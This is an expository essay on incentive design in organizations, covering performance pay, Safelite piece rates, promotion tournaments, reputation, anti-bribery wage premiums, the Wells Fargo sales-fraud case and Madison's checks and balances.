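The hope of re-election encourages good conduct only as far as voters can tell good conduct from bad. Re-election rewards popularity, which a president can also win by hiding a failure until after the vote. The hope of another term also restrains an ambitious president less when defeat looks likely, and the president is then tempted again to hold on to power by other means. The Twenty-second Amendment, ratified in 1951, stops anyone from being elected president more than twice, so every second-term president now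 lacks the incentive of re-election, as Hamilton feared.

Economists have since worked out when rewards can align people's interests with their duties inside an organization. The reward may be a share of measured output, a promotion, a good reputation with other employers, or pay high enough that people don't want to lose the job.

### Pay linked to output

Consider again the officer who buys paper for a public body. Suppose her effort e saves her employer an average of e dollars a year and is as unpleasant to her as losing ce²/2 dollars. A higher c means that each extra bit of effort is more unpleasant. Her employer sees only the measured saving, which is e plus luck. Luck averages zero and has variance σ². Her pay is a fixed salary plus a share b of the measured saving.

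*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), and Gibbons's *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001) both derive the best value of b, the officer's share of the savings. An extra dollar of savings earns her b and costs her ce in added effort, so she raises her effort e until the two are equal, at e = b/c. A larger share makes her work harder, but it also makes her income depend more on luck. If she dislikes risk to a degree r, the uncertainty is as bad for her as losing rb²σ²/2 dollars for certain. Her employer is large enough not to mind the risk.

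The combined gain of officer and employer is therefore the saving, minus the cost of her effort, minus the cost of the risk she bears:

b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²σ²/2

Raising b slightly increases the saving, net of effort, at a rate of (1 − b)/c, and increases the cost of risk at a rate of rbσ². The best share makes these two rates equal, which gives:

b = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

The fixed salary does not appear in the result, because it only divides the gain between the officer and her employer. If she did not mind risk, r would be zero and the best share would be 100%. She would keep every dollar she saved and pay her employer a fixed fee, much as a franchisee does. If luck affected the savings far more than her effort did, the best share would be close to zero and her pay would be almost all salary.

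Suppose the officer would save $50,000 a year if she kept all the savings, so c is 1/50,000, and suppose r is 1/100,000. She would then give up $500 a year to avoid typical swings of $10,000 in her income, but $50,000 to avoid swings of $100,000. If her employer measured the savings against the current market price of paper, luck might typically move the figure by $10,000. Changes in the cost of wood pulp might move it by $100,000 if the employer used last year's price instead.

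| Measure and share | Saving due to her effort | Combined gain after effort and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Market price, best share of 98% | $49,000 | $24,500 |
| Last year's price, best share of 33% | $16,700 | $8,300 |
| Last year's price, share of 98% | $49,000 | –$23,100 |

With the noisy measure and a 98% share, the officer works as hard as she does with the clean measure, but she bears so much risk that she and her employer would together be better off with no bonus. In practice she would refuse the job unless her employer raised her salary to make up for the risk, so the employer ends up paying for a badly measured bonus.

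The market price is useful even though the officer cannot influence it. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, pay should depend on any measure that adds information about what the agent did, even if only by showing how much of the result was luck. Holmström illustrates the principle with burglary insurance. If a householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much the burglar takes, the policy should have a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss in full.

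Many chief executives' contracts do not follow this advice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper for their Nobel prize, reports evidence that many executives earn more when luck alone improves their firm's results. Firms with a dominant shareholder do more to filter luck out of pay, so the problem may be partly that executives at other firms have gained control over how their pay is set. But filtering out luck is not always wise. Holmström points out that oil executives whose pay did not depend on the oil price would have poor incentives when deciding when to drill.

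Economists had trouble explaining why anyone should use a constant share. James Mirrlees showed that a flat wage with a severe penalty for very bad results can do better in the basic model. An extremely bad result is strong evidence of idleness, so a diligent agent rarely suffers the penalty but still works to avoid it. Holmström and Paul Milgrom answered that real agents can watch their results build up during the year. An agent close to a threshold will adjust her effort or timing to land on the right side of it, while a constant share gives her the same reason to save each dollar throughout the year.

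Economists have found it hard to confirm the prediction that employers use weaker incentives where luck matters more. The Academy describes the evidence from executive pay, franchising and sharecropping as mixed. One possible explanation is that people who don't mind risk choose risky work and accept strong incentives there, which would hide the pattern. A study of farm contracts in Renaissance Italy found the predicted relation only after accounting for the tendency of tenants who were more willing to take risks to grow riskier crops. Another explanation is that employers in uncertain businesses often don't know what the agent should do, so they leave the decision to the agent and pay for results.

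Most employees receive fixed pay, as Holmström notes. One reason is that performance measures are noisy, and another is that most of them, like the officer's savings on price, cover only part of a job.

### Piece rates at Safelite

Fitting car windows is unusually easy to measure. Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, already had a computer system that recorded how many units each installer fitted. Until January 1994 the company paid its installers by the hour. During 1994 and 1995 new managers gradually moved them to piece rates, which averaged $20 per unit. The company guaranteed about $11 an hour to anyone whose piece-rate earnings for the week came to less.

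*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) uses monthly records of 3,707 car-glass installers over 19 months, most of whom worked under both hourly wages and piece rates. Installers fitted an average of 2.69 units per eight-hour day on hourly wages and 3.23 on piece rates, a rise of 20%. This comparison is unreliable because demand for car glass depends on the weather and on how much people drive. After adjusting for the month and year, Lazear estimated that output per installer was about 43% higher under piece rates. The journal version (Lazear, 2000) reports an increase of 44%.

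Lazear then compared each installer's output before and after the switch. The same person fitted about 22% more units afterward, which is the best estimate of how much harder or faster people worked. Roughly half of the total gain therefore came from greater effort. Most of the rest probably came from changes in who worked at Safelite, though Lazear notes that the total would be overstated if the company had moved its best installers to piece rates first.

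Piece rates changed the makeup of the workforce. An hourly wage pays fast and slow installers the same, so fast installers have a reason to leave if other firms reward speed. Under piece rates they could earn more by staying, while the guarantee kept slow installers' pay about the same. The monthly departure rate rose by about 0.7 percentage points overall, but the most productive installers became less likely to leave relative to the others. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60%, nearly all because people who often took it left and people who seldom took it joined.

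An incentive scheme can therefore work partly through selection. But Safelite's scheme selected for speed, not the trustworthiness that a small partnership looks for. An employer who wants honest buyers cannot assume that a bonus for low prices will attract them.

The workers shared in the gain. A given installer's daily pay rose by about 10%, roughly half as much as output, and Lazear's 2000 paper reports that profits rose too. The improvement grew over the first year, so it did not come from novelty, which should have worn off.

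Paying by the unit tempts people to rush, so Safelite discouraged careless work. A badly fitted windscreen tends to break soon, and the records showed who had fitted it. The installer had to replace it without pay and buy the new glass before taking on paid jobs. Under another arrangement, the company assigned the repair to a randomly chosen colleague at the same shop, who also worked without pay. Colleagues knew whose mistake they were correcting and pressed repeat offenders to improve or resign.

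Safelite switched areas with low wages first rather than choosing at random. Comparing the same person before and after the switch removes lasting differences in skill, and adjusting for the date removes changes that affected the whole company at once. Neither step removes the effect of other improvements that the new managers might have made at a shop when its pay changed. The 22% estimate is still believable, partly because a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, which the Academy also cites, found that piece rates raised productivity by more than 20%.

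The result is less certain to hold for other jobs. Gibbons treats Safelite as an exception, because few jobs are as narrow and easy to monitor as fitting windscreens. Lazear also thought that piece rates might suit managerial and professional work less well. In *Output-Based Pay* (2003), he went further and said that much of the data seems inconsistent with the usual argument for tying executives' pay to their firm's output, which is that it motivates them.

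### Promotion as a prize

A firm may be able to tell which of two vice-presidents did better even if it cannot tell how much either added to its profits. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that this ranking can be enough to base pay on. In their model, two workers compete for prizes that the firm fixes in advance. Whoever produces more receives the larger prize, whatever the margin, and the other receives the smaller one. The firm therefore needs to observe only which worker produced more.

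When two workers compete for a larger and a smaller prize, each worker's output depends on her own effort and on luck. If they are evenly matched, a little more effort by one raises her chance of winning by an amount that depends on how much luck matters. Her expected gain from that effort is the increase in her chance multiplied by the gap between the prizes. Raising both prizes by the same amount would make more people want to enter the contest, but it would not make the contestants try harder.

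Suppose that luck follows a bell curve and typically moves each person's contribution over a career by $100,000. For an extra dollar of output to be worth a dollar to the person who produces it, the gap between the prizes must be 2√π times $100,000, or about $354,000 in lifetime pay. Producing $1,000 more then raises a contestant's chance of winning by about 0.28 percentage points, and 0.28% of $354,000 is about $1,000. If the effect of luck doubled, the gap would have to double too. If workers don't mind risk, the contest gives them the same incentive as a perfect piece rate.

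Lazear and Rosen observe that a vice-president's salary might triple on the day she becomes president, though her skills almost certainly have not tripled. This may be because the president's salary also motivates everyone who hopes to succeed her. In their account, the salary need not match what she adds as president, since the firm gets much of its return on it from the work of people below her.

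Comparing workers has other advantages. When a recession hurts two divisions equally, their managers' ranking stays the same, so neither loses a promotion because of it. A promise of promotion may also be easier to keep than a promise of a bonus. An employer who is the only judge of performance can avoid paying bonuses by claiming that nobody did well, but if one of two people must be promoted, that claim saves no money. The Academy makes the related point that outsiders can verify a promotion.

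A contest works poorly when the entrants are unequal. If one vice-president in the example starts with a known lead of $200,000, the reward for extra effort falls to 37% of its former value for both, because the leader will probably win anyway. A firm that knows who is stronger can set a handicap, though colleagues might not accept one in a contest for a real job. The model also depends on a fair amount of luck, because without it the slightest advantage would decide the outcome and contestants would have no stable level of effort to settle on.

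Bahcall argued that large raises on promotion draw people in big firms away from useful work, while in Lazear and Rosen's model a large raise makes people more productive. They disagree mainly about how people win promotions. Lazear and Rosen assume that the job goes to whoever produced more, and that contestants don't collude or communicate. If people can win through flattery or by damaging a rival's work, a bigger prize will encourage that behavior. Promotion contests are therefore safest where the judges can recognize good work and the contestants have little influence over one another's results.

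### Reputation with other employers

A person on a fixed salary may also work hard to impress her next employer. The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that this motive could often replace explicit incentive contracts. Holmström tested the idea with a formal model in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, written in 1982 and published in 1999. Heinsalu later corrected some mathematical errors in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (2018) but found that the results were qualitatively unchanged.

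In the model, a manager's output is the sum of her talent, her effort and luck. Neither she nor any employer knows her talent at the start. Employers see her output each year and compete to hire her, so her pay next year equals what they expect her to produce. Since they cannot tell talent from effort, she can try to look more talented by working harder. Employers allow for the effort they expect, so on average they do not overestimate her talent. She keeps working hard because if she worked less than they expected, they would think she was less talented.

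The incentive weakens as employers learn more about her. Suppose luck varies as much from year to year as talent does among new managers. Employers then give equal weight to their original expectation and each year's result. The first result makes up half of their estimate when they set her pay for the second year, but only a thirtieth when they set it for the thirtieth year. If she retires after 30 years and we ignore interest, an extra dollar of output brings her the following amounts in later pay.

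| Year of career | Later pay from one extra dollar of output |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2.99 |
| 10 | $1.07 |
| 20 | $0.40 |
| 29 | $0.03 |
| 30 | $0.00 |

Effort is efficient when an extra dollar of output brings the manager one dollar. In this example, she works too hard at first, about the right amount after ten years, and too little after that. By her last year, her reputation is nearly fixed and she has no future employer to impress. The president Hamilton describes, who has no hope of re-election, reaches the same problem after four years.

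Reputation lasts longer as an incentive if talent changes over time, since employers then need to keep watching. Holmström showed that under some narrow assumptions effort can settle at the efficient level, as Fama had suggested. One assumption is that the manager cares as much about pay in the distant future as about pay next year, and a less patient manager will work less than the efficient level.

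Career concerns can also encourage the wrong behavior. Holmström gives the example of students who work hard for grades in a course that teaches them nothing useful. A manager who worries about her reputation may want to take more or fewer risks than the firm would like. Holmström mentions that many firms consider their younger managers too cautious.

Other employers must also be able to see the results. They may learn of a surgeon's or a fund manager's record, but few outsiders will learn that an officer in a public body of 30,000 people bought paper at a good price. For work that outsiders cannot see, and for people close to retirement in any job, the organization has to provide the incentive itself.

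### A job worth keeping

A bribe can easily be larger than a bonus, so preventing bribery requires a different kind of reward. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) studied this problem among police officers and inspectors, whose decisions can be worth far more to a criminal than to the person who makes them. One of their solutions is to pay these officials more than they could earn elsewhere, monitor them, and dismiss those who take bribes.

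The amount by which a job is better than its holder's next-best alternative, added up over the time she expects to keep it, is its rent. Let R be the rent, B the bribe, and p the chance that someone detects the bribe and dismisses her. Suppose that she keeps the money even if she loses the job. Taking the bribe gains her B and costs her pR on average, so honesty pays when:

pR > B

With a bribe of $1,000 and a 10% chance of detection, the rent must exceed $10,000 to deter her. If she also had to return the bribe when caught, she would keep it only 90% of the time, and a rent above $9,000 would be enough. A fine or a prison sentence would lower the necessary rent further. So would any moral reluctance to take the bribe, which the calculation assumes she does not have.

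The condition formalizes Hamilton's remark about avarice guarding avarice. A greedy official refuses the bribe because she wants to keep her salary. It also implies that small bribes are easier to prevent than large ones. The paper supplier who offered fifty cents a box would pay the officer $50,000 a year. At a 10% chance of detection, her job would have to be worth over $500,000 more than her next-best one for her to refuse. Few public bodies would pay that to protect a $3 million paper contract. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would cut the necessary rent to $100,000.

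Better detection and higher pay are thus substitutes, and which is cheaper depends on the organization. The organization must pay the higher salary to everyone in the post, including people who would have been honest anyway. If 200 inspectors each need $1,000 a year above the going rate, it spends an extra $200,000 a year. It might deter as much bribery by spending part of that on auditors.

A wage premium also deters bribery less as retirement approaches. Ignoring interest, an inspector with ten years left and a premium of $1,000 a year has $10,000 to lose. In her final year she has only $1,000 to lose, so if the chance of detection is 10%, any bribe over $100 is worth taking. The organization can correct this by holding back some of the reward until the end, for example in a pension that she loses if she is dismissed for corruption. Lazear and Rosen describe a similar scheme in which workers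 post a bond when they start and get it back after satisfactory service. A bond has the added advantage that workers put up the money themselves, but many recruits could not afford one, and they would have to trust their employer not to invent a reason to keep it.

If nobody looks for bribes, p is zero and no salary is high enough to make honesty pay. Somebody must compare the officer's prices with those of other buyers, or ask why one supplier always wins. That person needs a reason to look, and a reason to report what she finds instead of selling her silence to an officer who now has a valuable job to protect. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) quotes a passage showing that Becker and Stigler themselves preferred to reward success in enforcement. An auditor who received a tenth of any overpayment she uncovered would earn $10,000 by exposing an officer who overpaid by $100,000.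 But the supplier who can spend $50,000 a year on the officer could easily offer the auditor more.

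## How ambitious people game incentive schemes

People can harm an organization without breaking its rules, by doing exactly what it rewards. For example, a purchasing officer who keeps 5% of whatever she saves could buy cheap paper that jams the printers, report the savings honestly, and collect her bonus. Ambitious people are more likely to do this because they want the reward more and so look harder for the easiest way to earn it.

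The management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). Universities hope that professors will teach well, but reward them mostly for research. American soldiers in the Second World War could expect to go home once they had won it, but those in Vietnam went home after a fixed tour of duty regardless of how the war was going, which gave them more reason to stay out of danger until then. Kerr partly blamed managers' fondness for objective measures, which leads them to reward whatever they can count.

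### When part of the job goes unmeasured

An employer who can measure only part of a job may do best to pay no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. They wanted to explain why employers pay fixed wages even where they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Under those conditions, an employer using a linear contract for a single task would do best to pay a large bonus. In their model, the worker has several tasks, and working harder on one can make the others more tiring.

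Suppose the purchasing officer negotiates prices and tests the paper. Her employer can measure exactly how much her negotiating saves, but can't tell how well she tests. On a fixed salary, she willingly spends 20 hours a week on each task. Every hour of negotiating saves $50. If she may keep a share b of the savings, she negotiates for 8b more hours a week. The extra work tires her, so she cuts testing by 4b hours. If she keeps half the savings, she negotiates for 24 hours and tests for 18.

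Her first extra hour of negotiating costs her almost nothing in effort, and she stops when one more would cost her as much as it earns, which is 50b dollars. The extra hours therefore cost her 25b dollars each on average, or 200b² in total. If an hour of testing is worth v dollars, the bonus changes the combined weekly gain of officer and employer by:

400b − 4vb − 200b²

The first term is the saving from extra negotiating, the second is the value of the lost testing, and the third is the cost of her effort. The best share is b = 1 − v/100, or zero if v is more than 100.

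| Value of an hour of testing | Best share of savings | Weekly gain from a half share | Weekly gain from a full share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $150 | $200 |
| $50 | 50% | $50 | $0 |
| $100 | 0% | –$50 | –$200 |
| $150 | 0% | –$150 | –$400 |

Luck plays no part in this example and the officer does not mind risk, so the only argument against giving her a full share is that she would neglect testing. When testing is worth $100 an hour, that is enough to rule out any bonus. A bonus would lead her to replace each hour of testing with two hours of negotiating, which are also worth $100 in total, so her employer would gain nothing and she would be more tired.

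How much of her savings an employee should keep depends on how far negotiating displaces testing. If extra negotiating had no effect on her testing, she should keep everything she saves. If she cared only about her total hours, she would give all of them to whichever task paid better, and even a tiny bonus for savings would end the testing. Holmström and Milgrom raise the same worry about teachers, who might neglect curiosity and creative thinking if they were paid by their pupils' test scores.

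One remedy is to split the job between a buyer, who earns a large share of the savings, and a tester, who earns a salary. Neither task then takes time from the other, but the organization has to pay a second person. The two will also quarrel, because the buyer gains nothing from good paper and the tester can reject every cheap brand without losing money when the price rises.

Another remedy is subjective judgement, where a supervisor bases the officer's bonus on her whole year, including the jammed printers. This takes the time of somebody who knows the work, and it gives the officer a reason to please the supervisor as well as to buy good paper.

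An employer might also try to measure the neglected task. Wells Fargo, a large US bank, did this, and its employees learned to fake the second measure too.

### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo wanted its branches to sell existing customers more products, such as savings accounts, credit cards and second checking accounts. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors produced with an outside law firm, describes how the branch division, known as the Community Bank, kept raising its sales goals until 2013. People there called the goals "50/50 plans" because the division's leaders expected only half of the regions to meet them.

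Managers ranked regions and districts against one another and could check sales against the plan every day. In Los Angeles, district managers dressed in costumes and formed a gauntlet that each manager ran down to report sales at a whiteboard. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter for them, and one who made 13 could earn $800. The difference comes to roughly $2 for each extra sale over a quarter of about 62 working days.

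Few people would commit fraud for $2. The law firm reviewed 1,341 investigation records of employees who had left over sales misconduct and found that the employees often blamed pressure to meet goals and seldom mentioned bonuses. These employees had reason to prefer that explanation, but the bank's own investigators had also reported in 2004 that employees cheated because they feared losing their jobs.

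The theory that people won't cheat if their job is worth keeping assumes that only cheating puts the job at risk. At Wells Fargo, bankers could also lose their jobs for honestly reporting that they had missed their sales goals. If a banker has a 20% chance of being fired for missing her goal and a 5% chance of being fired for faking sales, cheating is safer, and the more she values her job, the more tempted she will be to cheat.

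Some bankers opened accounts for relatives. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21. Others opened accounts for customers without asking them. The bank tracked quality by checking whether customers put money into their new accounts, so some bankers moved a customer's money from an existing account into the new one, a practice known as "simulated funding". The bank also surveyed customers by phone, so some employees entered false phone numbers for customers who might complain.

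The *Consent Order* (2016) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reports the results of the bank's own analysis, covering May 2011 to July 2015. The bank found 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorized and that employees may have funded in this way, plus 565,443 credit-card accounts for which employees may have applied without permission. About 99,000 of these accounts incurred fees, totaling about $2.4 million.

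The scheme did little for Wells Fargo either. Its directors found that low-quality accounts cost the bank money. Removing all the suspect and unfunded accounts would have lowered its cross-selling figure, which stood at 6.16 at the end of 2013, by no more than 0.04 in any quarter. The division also set each year's goals as growth over the previous year's results, so useless accounts raised the next year's goals and bankers had to open still more of them.

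### What the bank's controls saw

Wells Fargo had five internal functions that could have raised the alarm, and all of them saw part of the problem.

| Function | What it saw | Why it did not stop the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Investigations | Cases of sales gaming rose from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004 | It advised cutting or dropping sales goals, but apparently nobody passed the advice to the division's head |
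| Human Resources | A project team reported in 2012 that sales-based ratings made employees fear for their jobs | The division's personnel chief answered to the division's head, who kept the sales model |
| Corporate Risk | The chief risk officer worried about excessive sales pressure by 2012 | He could not order changes and depended on the division's own risk officer for information |
| Law Department | Employment lawyers dealt with group dismissals from 2002 on | They concentrated on lawsuits by dismissed staff, which cost little |
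| Audit | Reports showed misconduct rising | Auditors tested whether the bank caught offenders, and did not study why people offended |

The audits show that a control can work as designed and still fail to serve its purpose. In 2012 the auditors examined whether the division's bonus plans encouraged misconduct and concluded that measures of service and quality adequately balanced the sales targets. They relied mainly on the plan documents and did not interview bankers. In 2013 they rated the division's process for detecting misconduct "Effective", because it found offenders and the bank dismissed them.

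Carrie Tolstedt, who led the division from 2007 to 2016, also controlled what outsiders learned about it. When a regional executive, Lisa Stevens, discussed sales pressure with the chief risk officer in 2012, Tolstedt told her to stop. In 2004 Tolstedt had herself written to John Stumpf, later the chief executive, to warn that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble".

By late 2013 Stumpf knew that the bank was dismissing about 1,000 branch employees a year over sales practices, or 1% of the division's workforce. He took this as a sign that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the figure covered only employees the bank had caught, and it recurred every year. A presentation to the board's risk committee in May 2015 mentioned 230 dismissals. The directors learned the total since 2011, about 5,300, only from the September 2016 settlements.

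The directors had an interest in stressing how much others had hidden from them, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. But according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, the bank later admitted to prosecutors that the division's top managers had known of unlawful practices as early as 2002 and had played them down to the board.

### Penalties and pay recovery

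Wells Fargo's first penalties were modest for a bank of its size. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $100 million to the CFPB, $35 million to another federal regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles (CFPB, 2016). In February 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to end criminal and civil investigations, and prosecutors agreed not to prosecute if it met their conditions for three years. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* lists the changes that counted in the bank's favour, including a new chief executive and eight new independent directors out of 13.

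The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets in 2018 and removed the cap in 2025. It ended the rest of that enforcement action on 5 March 2026, after two outside reviews of the bank's improvements (Federal Reserve, 2026). The bank had once faced more than a dozen regulatory orders. Only one public enforcement action remained that March, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

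The bank abolished product sales goals in its branches from October 2016. It moved more of branch employees' pay into their salaries and based the remaining bonuses on customer service. In the multitask model, weaker incentives like these are better when an important part of the job is hard to measure. The bank still needed to supervise its employees. It also began emailing customers to confirm that they had authorized new accounts, and planned 15,000 to 20,000 branch inspections a year.

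Wells Fargo also took money back from its leaders. Stumpf and Tolstedt lost about $135 million between them, of which the bank had already paid out only $28 million. The rest was unvested share awards and options that Tolstedt still held. Delayed pay is easier to recover because the organization can withhold it.

Deferring pay is expensive, though. An executive who values a dollar due next year at 90 cents values a dollar due in five years at 59 cents, so the bank would have to promise her about $1.69 in five years to replace each dollar of immediate pay. Deferral also does little to restrain a branch banker with a $250 bonus, in a division where annual staff turnover reached 41%. Executives still owed millions also have a strong reason to keep bad news quiet until they are paid.

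Someone must also decide to withhold the pay. In February 2015 the chief risk officer and the head of human resources advised against cutting any 2014 pay over sales practices because they believed the division was dealing with the problem.

### Sabotage and lobbying

The bankers at Wells Fargo deceived customers and gamed the bank's measuring systems. Ambitious people can also get ahead by influencing their colleagues and superiors, especially when the reward is a promotion.

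Lazear analyzed the first possibility in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989). A promotion contest rewards a contestant for doing better than a rival, which she can also do by making the rival do worse. In the earlier example of two vice-presidents competing for a promotion worth $354,000, each gains about $1,000 by producing $1,000 more or by causing the other to produce $1,000 less, perhaps by withholding a customer's complaint until it is too late to fix the problem. The firm gains $1,000 from the extra output but loses $1,000 from the sabotage.

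Lazear proposed narrowing the pay gap where workers can harm one another. Halving the gap to $177,000 would halve the reward for both sabotage and honest effort, so a smaller gap makes sense only where harming a rival is fairly easy. The firm could instead keep the large gap and put the rivals in different cities, though that would make it harder for them to help each other.

Rankings can do damage even when the people being ranked cannot harm each other. Shelley Freeman, who had run Wells Fargo's Los Angeles region and promoted its place in the sales rankings, wrote in 2012 that in her experience rankings encouraged more bad behaviour than good.

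*An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988), by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, studies how employees lobby their superiors. Influence activities are attempts to sway a decision in one's own favour, such as polishing a presentation, courting the boss or leaving out an unfavourable figure. They can waste a lot of time even if the boss is honest and sees through most of them. If five department heads each spend 100 hours arguing over who gets the best office, the organization loses 500 hours of work without gaining any office space.

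Milgrom and Roberts's main remedy is to limit the boss's discretion. If the longest-serving department head always gets the best office, nobody has a reason to argue. Such a rule does little harm when a decision matters a lot to employees but hardly at all to the organization. For example, an airline might let cabin crew choose their routes in order of seniority, since most crew can work most routes.

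The same rule would be costly for choosing a chief engineer. Suppose letting the boss choose freely gets the firm a better engineer, worth an extra $200,000 to it, but the candidates waste $50,000 worth of time on lobbying. The firm should put up with the lobbying. Some of what the candidates tell the boss will also be true and useful, and a boss who refuses to listen loses it.

Lobbying is another drawback of subjective judgement. The supervisor who sets the purchasing officer's bonus can take account of the jammed printers, but the officer can spend an afternoon persuading her that the printers are to blame. A smaller bonus would give the officer less reason to lobby, but also less reason to buy well.

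### Adding subordinates for status

Managers may also want larger departments for the status that comes with them. The LessWrong essay *Why Large Bureaucratic Organizations?* (johnswentworth, 2024) suggests that this motive explains much of the size and waste of big organizations. Status here means a position in a dominance ranking, in which lower members give way to higher ones.

Newcomers tend to enter such a ranking near the bottom. When researchers moved the males of one group of rhesus monkeys into another, nine of the 11 ended up below every resident. A manager can therefore rise without fighting anyone if she brings in people below her, usually by paying them. Her own boss has little reason to object, because it is grander to command someone with many subordinates than someone with few.

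In johnswentworth's model, managers hire until the budget runs out and then fight for a bigger one. They also have reason to make their work look difficult and to avoid solving problems for good, which would leave their staff with less to do. johnswentworth is not very confident in the model but thinks it fits most large organizations well.

Several readers disagreed in the comments. One asked why, if large organizations are so wasteful, small shops had lost so many customers to Walmart, which offered lower prices and more choice. Another, jmh, had not found that dominance drives most managers, and argued that leaner rivals should have taken business from large, wasteful companies. A third, TAG, pointed out that thousands of people need some kind of hierarchy to coordinate their work.

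The commenter faul_sname showed how hiring that looks wasteful can be profitable. If a company has a billion users who each bring in 25 cents a year, an employee who costs $250,000 covers her cost by attracting a million more users, an increase of 0.1%. She might spend her whole career on tiny improvements that look pointless to an outsider and still make the company money.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that status explains why large organizations exist. The essay's main evidence on rank comes from animals, and the essay does not measure whether managers hire more people than their firms need. Asked for a test, johnswentworth proposed checking whether large organizations hire because they have profits to spend, or earn profits because they have hired. It is easier to believe the narrower claim that some managers will add unnecessary staff when somebody else pays for them. Another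 commenter, George Ingebretsen, expected that most managers would rather have a subordinate's salary than the subordinate. A manager in a large firm gains rank from an idle subordinate and loses almost nothing, whereas in a firm of five an idle colleague visibly reduces everyone's pay.

The organization could make managers bear some of the cost. If the purchasing officer received 5% of whatever her department left unspent, an unnecessary assistant on $60,000 would cost her $3,000 a year. But a useful assistant who mainly helped other departments would cost her just as much, so she might refuse to hire one. This is another case of the multitask problem, with savings as the measured task.

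An organization could stop linking rank and salary to the number of people a manager supervises. Managers would then gain less from unnecessary hiring, but fewer of them would want to run the departments that do need 500 people. The organization could instead require a central office to approve every new post, but that would slow urgent hiring, and department heads would lobby the central office.

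## Checks and balances: dividing power so that interests oppose

A central office that approves every new post will restrain department heads only if its own staff have a reason to refuse requests. Madison described the general problem in *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788. The proposed American constitution divided power among a legislature, a president and courts, but he did not expect a written division to last by itself. He wanted to arrange the offices so that the people holding them would keep one another within their assigned powers.

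For the branches to check one another, Madison argued, each needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. Applied strictly, this would mean that the people chose every senior official, through separate channels. Madison made an exception for judges, because the job requires special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon frees judges from a sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. He also thought that officials should not depend on another branch for their pay. If the legislature could cut judges' salaries, their independence in everything else would exist only in name.

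Each branch also needs enough power to resist the others, in proportion to the danger they pose. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers with different methods of election and to strengthen the president. He doubted that an absolute veto was the right way to strengthen the president, who might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis.

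Finally, the people in each office need a personal motive to use those means. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" and that the official's interest must be tied to the rights of the office. A president who lets the legislature take over presidential powers, for example, ends up with a less important job. Madison regarded elections as the main control on government and called these arrangements "auxiliary precautions".

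He believed that people already used the same method in private affairs and in lower offices. The storekeeper who counts the boxes of paper meets all three conditions if the purchasing officer neither hired her nor sets her pay, the accountant will not pay an invoice until she has signed for the delivery, and she must answer for missing stock. The check fails if any one of these is missing. If the officer writes her annual appraisal, she will probably sign even if boxes are missing. If she can only send a memo, the supplier will be paid anyway, and if nobody ever counts her stock, she has no reason to open the boxes.

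### Division of labour, rules and inspection

Many organizations divide work without creating checks. A public body may have one employee buy paper and another store it because each gets better at a narrower job. If the storekeeper has to accept whatever arrives, the buyer can overpay or order too much as easily as if one person did both jobs.

Likewise, a legislature that only passed laws and a president who only carried them out could not stop each other. The American constitution therefore gives each branch a part in the others' work. The Heritage Foundation, a US think tank, explains that the Senate has a role in appointments and treaties, the legislature can impeach executive officials and judges, and the president can veto bills. In Madison's scheme, this mixing gives each branch its means of resisting the others, though some opponents of the constitution complained that it violated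 the separation of powers.

A rule, by contrast, might require the officer to get three quotes for every large order, but a dishonest officer can get two of them from the supplier's cousins. The rule restrains her only if somebody else compares the quotes and can stop the order.

As the officer's superior, the head of procurement can inspect her work and overrule her, but she cannot overrule the head. Somebody must then inspect the head, and somebody else must inspect that person, until the chain reaches a chief executive or ruler whom nobody inspects. Checks and balances avoid this by having officials of similar standing restrain one another. Most large organizations use both methods. The storekeeper and the officer may both ultimately answer to the same chief executive, but a chief executive with 30,000 employees cannot check each delivery and relies on the two of them to check each other.

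### Four steps in a decision

Fama and Jensen offer a practical way to decide which powers to separate. They divide a decision into four steps: initiation (proposing what to do), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring and rewarding people's performance). They call initiation and implementation "decision management" because the same people usually do both, and they call ratification and monitoring "decision control".

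The six owners of the workshop can do all four steps themselves. Most decision makers in a large organization bear almost none of the losses from their bad decisions, so Fama and Jensen expect surviving organizations of this kind to separate the management of decisions from their control. An employee may manage some decisions and control others, but should not have the only say at every step of the same decision. A department head, for example, may propose her own budget and approve her subordinates' expenses.

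Large organizations divide power partly through hierarchy, with each level approving and reviewing what the level below proposes. Colleagues add information that superiors lack, since people who work together easily learn who is competent. At the top, a board can hire, dismiss and pay the senior managers.

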